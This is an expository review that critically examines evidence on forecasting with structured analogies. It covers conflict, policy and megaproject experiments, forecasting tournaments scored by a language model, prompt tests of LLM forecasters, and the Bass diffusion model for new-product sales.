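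A better comparison would count everyone the researchers asked for analogies, including those who thought of none and just picked an outcome. The published tables allow this for the six conflicts that had a real unaided group. In those conflicts, experts asked for analogies were right about 43% of the time, and experts asked only for a forecast were right about 32% of the time. This 11-point gap is close to the published 14, so excluding experts without analogies does not explain the overall result, although differences in who chose to take part still could.

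The 60% figure is much harder to interpret. Out of 141 attempts at structured analogies, 44 produced no analogy and only 23 met both conditions, two analogies and direct experience. Nobody assigned experts to meet these conditions, so those who did may have done well because they knew more about that type of dispute or worked harder on the form. Specialists with more years of experience did no better, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But someone with few years in conflict management can still know a great deal about, say, hospital pay.

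The extra analogies may not explain the whole difference in accuracy, because the rule uses only the highest-rated case. A second analogy changes the forecast only if the expert rates it at least as high as the first. Still, an expert with several cases has a better chance of including one close match, and comparing cases may improve the ratings. A researcher could separate these effects from the experts' knowledge by recruiting experts who know several similar cases and randomly asking some of them for only one.

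Green and Armstrong describe the two conditions as criteria for identifying an expert. For that purpose, it matters less whether the analogies made people accurate or only revealed what they knew. In either case, a manager who has ten completed forms can give more weight to people with several analogies and direct experience. The finding does not show that a forecaster with one good case would do better by adding another.

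Either use would need more evidence than 23 forecasts, which is fewer than three per conflict, so a single answer can move the average by several points. If the 23 forecasts were independent, 60% correct would be compatible with a true accuracy between roughly 40% and 80%. The P value for this comparison, again one-sided, was 0.04, but Green and Armstrong also compared several other subgroups, and each extra comparison makes it more likely that one looks impressive by chance.

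The forecasts are not independent, because everyone who forecasts the same conflict reads the same description and may be misled in the same way. All eight unaided experts and all seven game theorists got the telephone takeover wrong. Green and Armstrong allow for this by using the eight conflicts, rather than the 203 forecasts, as the units of their test. But 66 experts made those forecasts, about three each, so one expert's habits can affect the results for several conflicts.

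With only eight conflicts, the results also depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose. Green and Armstrong acknowledge this limit, and Green adds that he may have favoured disputes on which information was readily available. Later experiments tested the procedure on policies, large projects and demand.

Beating the unaided experts is a lenient test of analogies, because they were right 32% of the time when chance was 28%. Nobody in these studies forecast from a count of how real pay disputes or hostile bids usually end, though that might also have beaten the unaided experts. The benchmark is still a reasonable description of what organisations do. Green cites a 1987 survey of 59 forecasting practitioners in which 85% said their organisations used expert opinion to forecast competitors' actions, while 8% used formal game theory and 7% role playing.

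Simulated interaction, the most demanding comparison available, did better than structured analogies in every conflict except the water dispute, where the two were almost level. Its 62% accuracy covers all 105 role-plays, whereas structured analogies reached 60% only among a selected minority of experts. But simulated interaction needs more people. Green's first study used 933 participants to produce 158 forecasts, about six people per forecast, while an expert working alone with structured analogies typically took half an hour.

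## Later experiments on policies, large projects and demand

Green and Armstrong's experts chose among three to six outcomes. Governments and companies often need to forecast a quantity instead, such as the share of people who will take up a subsidy. Some later studies tested analogies on such forecasts.

The later experiments on policies and projects used a version called semi-structured analogies. Experts still list and rate their analogies, but they make the final forecast themselves instead of leaving it to an administrator's rule. Suppose, hypothetically, that an expert rates a past subsidy for home computers as the closest analogy to a new laptop subsidy, and believes that 60% of eligible people took it up. A rule that uses the closest analogy gives a forecast of 60%. The expert may instead forecast 80%, thinking that students need laptops more than families needed home computers, and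 nobody can then tell how much the analogy contributed. In the conflict experiment, experts' own final forecasts were slightly less accurate than the rule's, so results from the semi-structured version may understate the accuracy of the original method.

### Two government digital schemes

In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) compared forecasting methods using two schemes run by a digital-planning agency in an EU country. One paid undergraduates up to €400 towards a laptop. The other offered parents of high-school pupils training in internet safety, a certification exam and two months of broadband. The agency had made no forecasts for either scheme and had chosen the incentives ad hoc. Nikolopoulos and colleagues say this is common practice because outside forecasts cost money and delays can end EU funding.

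The agency invited 300 experts, and 55 took part. Twenty forecast unaided and 20 used semi-structured analogies. Ten used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. Their summary gave the average, highest and lowest forecasts, with the reasons for the two extremes, and the experts revised once.

The remaining five met in a restaurant for three hours with a facilitator. After an hour of introductions and dinner, each listed and rated analogies and made a forecast alone. They then repeated the process aloud until they agreed on a single forecast.

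The table gives the average error of each method as a percentage of the actual outcome.

| Quantity | Actual outcome | Unaided | Semi-structured analogies | Delphi | Discussion group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who bought a laptop | 87.0% | 12 | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Time until half the students took part | 3.5 weeks | 214 | 146 | 111 | 71 |
| Parents trained | 52.2% | 47 | 41 | 27 | 5 |
| Parents certified | 31.3% | 56 | 44 | 36 | 36 |
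| Parents who got broadband | 15.0% | 146 | 191 | 167 | 100 |
| Average | | 95 | 87 | 69 | 43 |

Compared with unaided judgment, the average error fell by 8.4% with analogies, 27% with Delphi and 54.4% in the discussion group.

Analogies did worse than unaided judgment on laptop purchases and broadband, and the 8.4% depends entirely on the question about weeks, which dominates the average because the actual figure was so small. Without that question, the average error is 65% for unaided experts and 72% for experts using analogies. The other four outcomes are all shares of eligible people, so their errors can also be averaged in percentage points, which gives nearly equal results of 18.5 points unaided and 18.9 with analogies.

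Even the gain on the weeks question comes from a comparison with some very poor unaided forecasts. Nikolopoulos and colleagues divided the experts into higher- and lower-expertise groups by self-rating and years of experience. Unaided experts in the lower group missed by 12 weeks on average, and those in the higher group by less than two. With analogies, both groups missed by about five weeks.

The same pattern appears when the errors for all five questions are averaged:

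| | Lower expertise | Higher expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | 125% (11 experts) | 59% (9 experts) |
| Semi-structured analogies | 86% (12 experts) | 89% (8 experts) |

Nikolopoulos and colleagues conclude that analogies improve forecasts more as expertise rises, but in their own figures analogies helped the less expert participants, while the more expert did considerably better without them. Perhaps people who know a field already draw on relevant cases, and having to name cases explicitly leads them to use a poor match. But the groups had only 8 to 12 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

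Many of the 20 experts asked for analogies had none. They listed an average of about 0.8 per scheme, with a similarity rating of around 7 out of 10. Green and Armstrong had counted people without analogies as unaided, but Nikolopoulos and colleagues kept all 20 experts in the analogies group. This comparison is fairer, but it makes any benefit of analogies look smaller because some of the 20 were in effect forecasting unaided.

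Experts seemed to forecast more accurately when they gave two or three analogies. Those who rated their analogies as highly similar also did better than those who gave middling ratings or had no analogies. But the experts gave few analogies overall, so not many of them can have supplied two or three, and those who did may have known more about the subject. The same problem affects the 60% result from the conflict experiment.

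Analogies did not make the experts better at judging their own uncertainty. Each expert gave a range that was supposed to contain the outcome 90% of the time. The ranges contained it 38% of the time for unaided experts and 36% of the time for experts with analogies.

### Delphi and the discussion group

Most of Delphi's 27% improvement over unaided forecasting was present before the experts saw each other's answers. In the first round they forecast unaided, as the 20 experts in the unaided group did, but their average error was 76% rather than 95%. It fell to 69% after they saw the summary and revised their forecasts. So about 19 of the 26 percentage points came from having different people, and only 7 from the method. The four Delphi experts with lower expertise seem not to have revised their forecasts, since their average errors were the same in both rounds.

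Nikolopoulos and colleagues also deliberately chose five people with higher expertise for the discussion group. Their average error was 64% before discussion, and their joint forecast had an error of 43%, so discussion appears to have removed about a third of the error. The joint forecast was 26% better than that of the unaided experts with higher expertise, whose error was 59%. This is about half the published improvement.

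Averaging may explain part of the discussion group's advantage. The figure for unaided judgment is the average of 20 people's separate errors, whereas the discussion group is scored on one joint forecast. Suppose 52% of parents take the training, and one expert forecasts 30% and another 70%. Their errors are 22 and 18 points, an average of 20, but the average of their forecasts is 50%, which misses by only 2 points without any discussion. A fairer test would average the 20 unaided forecasts and score the result, but readers cannot do this because the published tables give the size of each error without its direction.

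The discussion group also had more analogies, pooling three for the laptop scheme and four for the parents' scheme. No group held a discussion without using analogies, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of discussion from the effect of the extra analogies. Nikolopoulos and colleagues suggest testing such a group in future research.

They also repeated the analysis ten times, each time leaving out a random 10% of the sample, and the same methods always did best. This is some evidence that the ranking did not depend on one or two people. It does not show what a second group of five would have done, or how the methods would compare on a third scheme.

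In the conflict experiment, by contrast, experts who collaborated did no better than those who worked alone. Green and Armstrong had let them collaborate however they liked, whereas the five people in the restaurant had a facilitator and each made a forecast before hearing anyone else's, which makes it harder for one confident person to decide the group's answer.

The type of forecast probably matters too. When experts forecast a percentage, one person's high guess can offset another's low one, but a forecast that Iraq will bomb a dam can't be averaged with a forecast that Syria will release more water. Under the conflict experiment's rule, a case contributed by a colleague also changed the forecast only if it received the top rating, whereas any case could change the group's number in the restaurant study. These explanations are plausible but untested, and luck is another possibility because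 there was only one discussion group.

Other research gives reason to doubt that discussion groups generally beat Delphi. *Forecasting Methods and Principles*, Armstrong and Green's 2018 review of forecasting experiments, cites an earlier count of studies in which Delphi was more accurate than traditional meetings in five, about equal in two and less accurate in one. Delphi also beat ordinary surveys of experts in 12 of 16 studies. A well-run meeting that starts with individual forecasts may do better than a traditional one, but five joint forecasts by one group are not enough to establish that.

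### A disguised space mission

Litsiou, Polychronakis, Karami and Nikolopoulos ran a similar comparison, without Delphi, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, accepted for publication in 2019. The participants were MBA students with at least three years of industrial experience, whom the paper calls "semi-experts". They read a disguised account of a European space probe costing £250 million to £300 million, well below the billion dollars or euros that the paper cites as the usual threshold for a megaproject.

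Two of the three questions had yes-or-no answers (whether the mission would find water and whether it would take close-up pictures). Everyone answered both correctly with every method, so only the third question can show a difference between methods. The third question was how much of the mission's five scientific objectives the project would achieve, with five possible answers, each covering 20 percentage points. Unaided students chose the correct band 22.64% of the time, students using semi-structured analogies 27.27%, and discussion groups 57.14%. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

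Litsiou and colleagues describe the step from 22.64% to 27.27% as an improvement of around 20%. The percentages correspond to 12 correct answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44. If so, the same number of students were right each time, and the rate rose only because fewer of them answered the second time. (The paper says that 45 students used analogies, but no whole number out of 45 gives 27.27%.)

The groups' result also matches four right out of seven, although the paper mentions eight groups. If each group had been no more likely to be right than a single student with analogies, there would still have been about a 9% chance of four or more of the seven being right.

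The order of the tasks creates a further difficulty, because the same students answered the same question three times. They had five minutes for the unaided forecast and, two days later, 15 minutes for the one with analogies. About a week after the first session, they met in groups for much longer, with laptops and an internet connection. By then they had already thought about the mission twice, and they could look things up, perhaps even the identity of the mission. A simple remedy would have been to randomly assign different students to each method, with the same time and access to information.

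### Policy choices and a national economy

Before either of these experiments was published, Savio and Nikolopoulos had proposed structured analogies as an aid to government planning, in *A strategic forecasting framework for governmental decision-making and planning* (2013). A government often has several ways to carry out a policy, and running impact assessments and cost-benefit analyses on all of them takes too many resources. Savio and Nikolopoulos suggest first forecasting each option's effectiveness with a method that takes fewer resources, so that officials can pick the promising ones for fuller study. These forecasts only have to rank the options roughly. An error of 20 percentage points in a take-up rate may not matter if one option would reach 80% of people and another 15%.

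In *Long-Term Economic Forecasting with Structured Analogies and Interaction Groups*, Alghassab, Nikolopoulos and colleagues (2019) applied analogies to a much larger question, whether Saudi Arabia could reduce its dependence on oil. The 110 participants were 19 undergraduates, 73 MBA students and 18 professionals. They first chose five sectors for an unnamed country to invest in and, for each sector, named a country that had succeeded in it. After learning that the unnamed country was Saudi Arabia, they estimated what share of its income each sector would provide and rated how closely Saudi Arabia resembled the country that had succeeded in that sector.

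Alghassab and colleagues then multiplied each sector's expected share of Saudi income by its similarity rating. Participants expected foreign investment to provide 12% of income and rated the similarity to India, their successful example, at 2.5 out of 10, so the forecast for that sector became 3%. The forecast for tourism was much higher, at 17%, because they rated the similarity to the United Arab Emirates at 7.3 out of 10. The forecasts for the five sectors added up to 34%, which Alghassab and colleagues interpreted as a low impact on long-term growth.

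This calculation treats a lack of similarity as evidence of failure. If India and Saudi Arabia have little in common, India's success is a poor guide to what will happen in Saudi Arabia, and a forecaster should look for a better case or rely on other information. Low similarity does not imply that Saudi Arabia will achieve a quarter of what participants expected. Participants also had to name countries that had succeeded, so forecasters could not use their analogies to estimate how often such plans fail.

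Alghassab and colleagues say their aim was not to evaluate accuracy, and the Saudi forecast had no outcome to check it against. They did score the participants on one past event, Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, with the names removed. The error rate was 32% for undergraduates, 37% for MBA students and 17% for professionals, which compares groups of people rather than forecasting methods. The description mentioned a union of nations, a referendum on leaving it and oil fields, so some participants may have recognised Scotland and remembered the result.

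### Film revenues and consumer demand

Participants in the policy and space studies had to recall analogies from memory. *Providing support for the use of analogies in demand forecasting tasks* (Lee, Goodwin and colleagues, 2007) looked at how to help forecasters use analogies. Nikolopoulos and colleagues cite this research for two weaknesses of unaided experts, who may fail to recall similar cases or may recall unusual and inappropriate ones. A company with records of its past products can address the first weakness by giving forecasters a list, but the second remains because someone still has to decide which of the listed cases are relevant.

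In the 2012 paper *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer tested a method they call similarity-based forecasting on film revenues. As Armstrong and Green describe it, raters picked similar films from a database for each of 19 unreleased films and rated how similar they were. The researchers then adjusted the resulting revenue forecasts for advertising and for whether the film was a sequel. The errors were less than half those of simple and complex regression models, which estimate revenue from the characteristics of past films.

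The film study's result is the most favourable to analogies in any of the later studies, and it comes from a separate team. Films suit the method unusually well because there are many past releases with recorded revenues. A government planning its first laptop subsidy has no such database. The adjustments for advertising and sequels may also account for some of the accuracy, in which case the result supports combining analogies with a simple model.

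Lovallo and colleagues also studied private-equity investment decisions, where a comparison class of past cases performed better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. Both of their tests support searching widely and deliberately for cases rather than relying on the first ones that come to mind.

### The average error reduction of 40%

Armstrong and Green's 2018 review reports that structured analogies reduced error by about 40% on average across ten comparisons from three studies. The studies are their own conflict experiment, the experiment on the two digital schemes, and the film study. Litsiou and colleagues cite this figure as evidence for structured analogies.

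In the conflict experiment, structured analogies reduced forecast error by 21% overall, but according to the review their forecasts were "41% more accurate" than unaided ones. In the original results, 41% is the error reduction for the 23 forecasts by experts who had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one. It is also near the relative gain in accuracy for all forecasts, which rose from 32% to 46%, or by about 44%.

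Armstrong and Green give the average without listing the ten comparisons. They may have counted eight conflicts, one result for the digital schemes and one for the films. If each conflict counts as 41%, the digital schemes as 8% and the films as a little over 50%, the average is about 39%, close to the published figure. If each conflict counts as 21% instead, the average falls to about 23%. The average could therefore depend heavily on the conflict experiment and the figure used for it, though Armstrong and Green may have calculated it differently.

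An earlier review by the same two researchers and a colleague, *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015), put the error reduction from structured analogies at 57%, based on three papers. The researchers averaged the results within each paper before combining papers, so a paper with eight conflicts counted no more than a paper with one test. The summary figure fell from 57% to 40% in three years, so it is sensitive to which studies reviewers include and how they weight them.

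The three studies in the 2018 average also measure error differently. The conflict experiment counts wrong choices, the digital schemes study uses percentage errors, and the film study uses errors in revenue. The first two compare analogies with unaided judgment, but the film study compares them with regression, so an average meant to show whether analogies beat unaided experts should exclude it. The other two studies give error reductions of 21% and 8%, or about 15% on average. The space mission study, which came after the review, would add a reduction of 6%, but it rests on a single question.

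These results are not fully independent either. The digital-schemes team collected its own data, but it thanks Green and Armstrong for their comments, and Armstrong and Green thank Nikolopoulos for reviewing their 2018 paper. Nikolopoulos also co-wrote the space and Saudi studies. Such overlap is common in a small field, and nothing suggests that anyone acted improperly. None of the later studies gave the eight conflicts to a new set of experts, and the two later experiments that compared analogies with unaided judgment both left the final forecast to the participants. The evidence for the original procedure, with its fixed rule, therefore still comes mainly from the conflict experiment.

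## Analogies in forecasting tournaments and in language-model forecasts

Forecasting tournaments have produced far more data than the experiments on conflicts and policies, because thousands of people forecast hundreds of events and many explained their forecasts in writing. The organisers did not require a procedure for using analogies, but some forecasters used analogies anyway, and researchers can check whether those forecasters were more accurate.

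### How a language model scored 55,463 explanations

Karvetski and colleagues studied a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities for political, economic and security events, such as whether the six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. They could revise a forecast until the question closed.

Many of the 424,764 explanations were stock phrases, such as "Affirming prior forecast", which appeared more than 37,000 times. The researchers kept only each person's first explanation on a yes-or-no question, and only if it had at least ten words. That left 55,463 explanations, half of them no longer than 35 words.

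They gave each explanation to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, along with the question, the forecast and descriptions of sixty reasoning patterns. The model scored every pattern 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial or mixed evidence, or 2 for clear evidence. Three of the patterns bear directly on the use of past cases: "Analogies"; "Statistical Reasoning", which covers comparison classes and base rates; and "Inside View", which means that the forecaster analyses only the current situation and ignores past events and precedent.

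One participant put the chance of renewed talks with North Korea at 2%, because time was running out and Kim had not signalled he was willing. The participant cited no past case, so the explanation fits the description of Inside View. It would have contained an analogy if the participant had added that talks in some earlier dispute stayed suspended for years.

The scores are usable but rough. When the researchers repeated the scoring with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, its agreement with GPT-4o was 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They also had GPT-4o score a sample of 500 explanations one pattern at a time, and only 59.6% of the scores stayed the same. Whether the model counts something as an analogy therefore depends partly on which other patterns it is scoring in the same query.

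### Two measures of accuracy

Karvetski and colleagues compare a single forecast's Brier score with the crowd's, but they score a person over a whole season. For each question, they take the Brier score of the person's latest forecast on each day the question was open, use the group's median score for days before the person's first forecast, and average over the days. They subtract the result from the participants' average score and divide by the standard deviation of participants' scores. For example, a hypothetical forecaster who scores 0.15 on a question where the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.20 gets +0.5 for that question. The season score is the mean over all the questions the person answered.

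The season score depends much less on luck than the score for a single first forecast. A forecast of 10% can be excellent and still score badly if the event happens, but such accidents tend to cancel out over many questions. The season score also rewards people who revise their forecasts.

### What analogies add to other habits of reasoning

Analogies belong to a family of thirteen analytical patterns, and none of those tested correlated negatively with either measure of accuracy. To find out what each pattern adds to the others, the researchers used a regression that predicts accuracy from all the patterns at once and sets a pattern's weight to zero if it adds little. The table gives the weights for the three patterns about past cases and, for comparison, the weight for the pattern with the largest positive weight, a stated probability that matches the written argument.

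| Pattern | Weight for a single forecast | Weight for a season score |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 0 | 0 |
| Statistical Reasoning | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Inside View | 0 | −0.027 |
| Forecast and explanation match | 0.023 | 0.046 |

In an ordinary regression, which keeps every pattern, the weights on Analogies are 0.001 and 0.012. So once the other patterns are known, the presence of an analogy barely helps predict accuracy.

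Analogies may still be useful despite this result, because the patterns overlap. Another pattern, "Best Practices", includes weighing historical precedents against differences in the current case, which is also reasoning by analogy. And a forecaster who names a similar past event is by definition not taking a pure Inside View, so the benefit of analogies may show up in the regression as a benefit of avoiding Inside View. The negative weight for Inside View suggests that ignoring past cases indicates a weak forecaster more reliably than naming an analogy indicates a strong one. This would fit the study's broader result that the patterns together identify poor forecasters more reliably than the best ones.

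Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of participants' explanations, and statistical reasoning, which draws on past frequencies, appeared in 19%. Analogies appeared in at least 1%, the minimum for keeping a pattern in the analysis.

GPT-4o's training data might also have included the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015, leading it to favour explanations that proved right. Karvetski and colleagues tested for this with questions resolved in summer 2025, after the training data ended. A combined score based on all the patterns correlated with people's accuracy at 0.46, compared with 0.51 in the tournament, so hindsight probably explains little of the overall result. They did not report a separate result for Analogies in this test.

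### Comparison classes and the people who use them

The evidence for comparison classes is stronger. In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, Karvetski and five co-authors (2022) trained a program to detect comparison classes from the words in forecasters' explanations. The use of comparison classes was among the strongest correlates of a forecaster's accuracy. When Karvetski and colleagues applied the same program in 2026, its measure of comparison-class use had a correlation of 0.28 with the season score, the highest of the older text measures they tested. That correlation accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores between forecasters.

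The program did not seem to be merely detecting effort, as measured by the length of people's explanations. Length correlated with season score at 0.24, but it dropped out of a regression in which comparison classes kept the largest positive weight. Effort could still matter in other ways. For single forecasts, none of the older text measures had a correlation above 0.03, so comparison classes seem more typical of good forecasters than of good individual forecasts. Perhaps people who look up past frequencies also revise their forecasts more carefully, which improves only the season score.

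The tournament included an experiment that gives some evidence on cause and effect. The organisers randomly assigned some participants to training in probability, which covered comparison classes, averaging, trends and common biases. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones. The trained group scored higher on Statistical Reasoning and four other patterns, though not on Analogies. The two groups were almost equally accurate, with average season scores of −0.12 for the trained and −0.13 for the untrained. The trained group looked better in the tournament's second season (−0.07 against −0.46), but chance could explain a difference of that size in such a small sample. The training changed what people wrote without reliably changing their accuracy, so the correlation of 0.28 does not estimate how much a forecaster would gain by starting to use comparison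 classes.

The tournament is only indirect evidence about structured analogies. An explanation counts as containing an analogy if it mentions one similar event, even if the writer thought of that event after settling on a forecast. Nobody asked participants to follow a procedure or checked whether their analogies supported the right answer. The tournament provides a little evidence about people who happen to mention past cases, but the experiment on eight conflicts remains better evidence of what a procedure can do.

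### Telling a language model to use an analogy

Language models can also make the forecasts themselves, and researchers can give the same model the same question with and without an instruction to use analogies. This removes the problem that people who use analogies may be better forecasters for other reasons.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* tested 37 such instructions against a plain request for a probability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B answered 100 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The researchers measured the change in the Brier score (lower is better). The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, not far below the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

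The table shows the change produced by the instructions most closely related to past cases. Asterisks mark changes that were statistically significant after correcting for the number of instructions tested.

| Instruction to the model | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Consider how a similar past event unfolded | −0.002 | −0.007 |
| Combine the frequencies from several comparison classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
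| Start from the frequency of similar events, then adjust | −0.011 | −0.016* |
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Start from a prior probability and update it with each new fact | +0.030* | +0.025* |

The analogy instruction reduced the Brier score by about 1% in the main analysis, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The published test statistics imply a rough 95% interval from an improvement of 0.013 to a worsening of 0.009, so the experiment rules out a large effect on these questions but not a small one. The instruction did move forecasts further from 50%, to an average distance of 16 percentage points, compared with about 13 for the plain request.

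Asking for a frequency did somewhat better, but the improvement was significant only in the simpler analysis. That analysis treats about 390 forecasts as independent although they concern only 100 questions, so it overstates the evidence. In a second experiment, the researchers combined the more promising instructions and added two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Combining the two frequency instructions reduced the Brier score by just 0.004, which was not significant, and no other instruction produced a significant improvement.

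This is a weak test of forecasting by analogy. The researchers asked for only one similar event, rather than several cases with similarity ratings and matched outcomes. Many of the questions also had no useful analogy. One was whether the average temperature at Clermont-Ferrand's airport would be higher on 15 December than a week earlier. A forecaster needs weather records to answer that, rather than one similar past event. The 100 questions included some on conflicts and technology, but the paper doesn't report results for them separately. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might respond differently.

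### A language model in place of the experts

In Green and Armstrong's procedure, a language model would fill in the expert's form instead of giving a probability, and an administrator would apply the fixed rule to the completed form.

A language model can list twenty labour disputes in less than a minute, whereas many experts in the earlier experiments could not think of a single analogy. It may also help people notice when a case they already know applies, which Gick and Holyoak found they often fail to do. But the list is useful only if the cases are real and resemble the target in their causes. Language models sometimes invent events or get outcomes wrong, so someone must check each case against a reliable record. They might also favour surface similarity, as people do.

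The number of analogies would lose any value it has as a sign of expertise, because a language model can always produce another one, even if its training data contained little about the subject.

Language models cannot meet the condition of direct experience, because they have never taken part in a conflict such as a strike. How much this matters depends on why experts with direct experience did better. They may have known things that are seldom published, such as what a union would privately have accepted. If so, a model that works from published accounts would be in the same position as the experts with indirect knowledge, who were less accurate. But the conflict experiment cannot rule out that the better experts were simply more likely to have direct experience, and that the experience itself did not improve their forecasts. In that case, a model's lack of experience would tell us little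 about how well it forecasts.

Green and Armstrong also recommend using at least five experts. Five answers from one model are a poor substitute because they come from the same training data and are likely to share the same mistakes. Using models from different companies may help a little, though their training data overlap.

An expert who rates how similar a past strike is to a new one already knows how the past strike ended, and may rate it as more similar if it ended the way the expert expects the new one to end. Language models offer an advantage here that human experts cannot, because an administrator could have one model describe the past cases without their outcomes and a second model rate their similarity from those descriptions. The second model might still recognise a famous case, so this would work best with obscure ones.

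Recognition is a bigger problem for the target conflict itself. Green and Armstrong could disguise a conflict and ask their experts whether they recognised it. A model's training data may include the full history of the dispute, and the model's answer about whether it recognised the dispute would be poor evidence either way. A fair test therefore needs disputes that end after the model's training data do, and the administrator must block later news if the model can search the web. Researchers could then apply the same rule to the experts' and models' cases and compare the resulting forecasts with the models' direct forecasts.

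## How a past product supplies the numbers for a diffusion forecast

In the conflict experiments, forecasters used a past dispute to choose one of a few listed outcomes. A company launching a product has to decide how much to make each year, so it needs a sales forecast for each year. Sales forecasters use an equation that produces a sales curve from three numbers, and they usually take two of them from the history of an older product.

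### The Bass model

The best-known equation of this kind comes from the marketing researcher Frank Bass. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), he assumed that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought the product. He tested the model on eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the size and timing of their sales peaks well, though only on historical data.

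Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007), in *The Bass Model*, derive the equation from the chance that someone who has not yet bought the product will buy it now. That chance has two parts:

chance of buying now = p + q × (share of the market that has already bought)

The coefficient of innovation, p, stays constant. It covers people who respond to advertising or media reports, whatever their neighbours do. The second part starts at zero and grows as the product spreads, reaching half of q, the coefficient of imitation, when half of the eventual buyers have the product.

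Multiplying this chance by the number of people who have not yet bought gives the rate of new purchases. If Y is the number of adopters so far and m is the market potential, the differential equation is:

dY/dt = [p + q(Y/m)] × (m − Y)

Companies record sales by the year, so Bass also suggested a yearly form, which uses the total at the end of the previous year:

new adopters in year t = [p + q(Yₜ₋₁/m)] × (m − Yₜ₋₁)

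Solving the differential equation gives F(t), the share of eventual adopters who have bought the product t years after launch:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) ÷ (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

If q is larger than p, sales rise as imitation increases, then fall once few potential buyers remain. If p is larger, sales peak at launch and then decline, a pattern that Lilien and colleagues associate with blockbuster films.

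The word "imitation" is a little misleading, because q captures anything that makes a product more attractive as it spreads. Goodwin and colleagues give the example of smartphones, which became more useful as people wrote more apps for them. Kivirinta, Ali-Vehmas and colleagues (2004) point out in *Forecasting Market Demand for Mobile Broadcast Services in Finland*, a student project for a telephone company, that an S-shaped curve does not prove that anyone copied anyone else. The basic model covers only first purchases, so a household that replaces its television or buys a second one adds to sales but not to Y.

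### A market of one million buyers

Suppose that a new product has a million potential buyers, with p at 0.03 and q at 0.38. Two formulas give the peak directly:

time of peak sales = ln(q/p) ÷ (p + q)

peak sales per year = m(p + q)² ÷ 4q

Here q/p is 12.67, and its natural logarithm is 2.54. Dividing that by p + q, which is 0.41, puts peak sales 6.2 years after launch. The second formula gives 1,000,000 × 0.1681 ÷ 1.52, or about 111,000 sales a year at the peak. The table shows the results for other values of p and q.

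| p | q | Sales peak after | Peak sales per year | Adopters after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.38 | 6.2 years | 111,000 | 331,000 |
| 0.03 | 0.60 | 4.8 years | 165,000 | 515,000 |
| 0.0063 | 0.4282 | 9.7 years | 110,000 | 101,000 |

Raising q to 0.60 brings the peak forward by almost a year and a half and makes it about 50% higher, so a factory sized for the original peak would be too small to meet demand at the new one.

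The values in the first row are averages that forecasters often use when they have nothing better. Albers (2004), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch*, traces them to a 1990 review by Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, which combined the results of earlier studies. The third row is also a published average. Michelfelder and Morrin, in *Predicting Sales and Revenues for New Ventures with Diffusion Models*, take it from a 2003 paper by Pae and Lehmann. The two averages imply almost the same peak sales, but with the third row's values the peak comes three and a half years later and there are fewer than a third as many adopters after five years. Using average values therefore does little to justify a forecast.

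An average also doesn't show how much products differ. Albers lists more than 30 products, including black-and-white television, whose sales peaked after 3 years, and waste disposers, whose sales peaked after 25.

With the values in the first row, the yearly form of the equation gives 273,000 adopters after five years instead of 331,000, because it holds the chance of buying constant within each year while the number of adopters keeps growing. Its largest yearly total comes in the eighth year rather than the seventh. Forecasters who borrow p and q should therefore use them in the form of the equation that produced them.

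### Why m comes from somewhere else

A company with several years of sales data can estimate all three numbers by fitting the equation to that data. Lilien and colleagues require at least four observations. Even four may not be enough, because stable estimates need data from both the takeoff and the slowdown. According to the online marketing notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, these are the two events a forecaster most wants to predict.

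A new product has no sales data before launch, and waiting for them can take a long time. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, cite research in which really new consumer durables took ten years on average to take off. By then the company has made its main investments.

An older product can guide a forecast because the same diffusion pattern keeps recurring. Mahajan, Muller and Bass (1995), in *Diffusion of New Products*, call the Bass model an empirical generalisation that holds for many products and services in many countries. This is a good reason to borrow the equation but a weaker one to borrow a particular p and q, since products whose curves have the same general shape can peak decades apart.

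Most researchers advise against borrowing m. The coefficients p and q are rates, so they can carry over from a small market to a large one, but m is a number of people, which depends on the size of the market. Because m scales the whole curve, a value that is 20% too high makes the forecast for every year 20% too high but does not change the date of the peak.

Forecasters usually estimate m from surveys, population figures or managers' judgment. In a survey, they ask potential customers how likely they are to buy. People find this hard to answer for an unfamiliar product, and imitators may not know whether they want it until they hear from an owner. Respondents may also overstate their interest in a respectable product, such as an exercise machine, and understate it for a car that burns a lot of fuel.

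Researchers can correct the survey answers with weights. In one scheme that the 2014 review describes, each person who gives the most favourable answer counts as 0.96 of a buyer, and each person who gives the next most favourable counts as 0.36. If 20 people out of 100 gave the first answer and 30 gave the second, together they would count as 30 buyers. Such weights can come from how often survey answers led to purchases of earlier products, in which case m also depends on an analogy.

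Population figures set an upper limit on the number of buyers, such as the number of households for a household appliance, but someone still has to judge what share will ever buy. Managers can badly misjudge this share. According to Albers, T-Mobile at first thought that only business users would need mobile phones. The more common worry is exaggeration. Managers who want money for their product have a motive to overstate its market, and those who helped develop it may sincerely expect too much.

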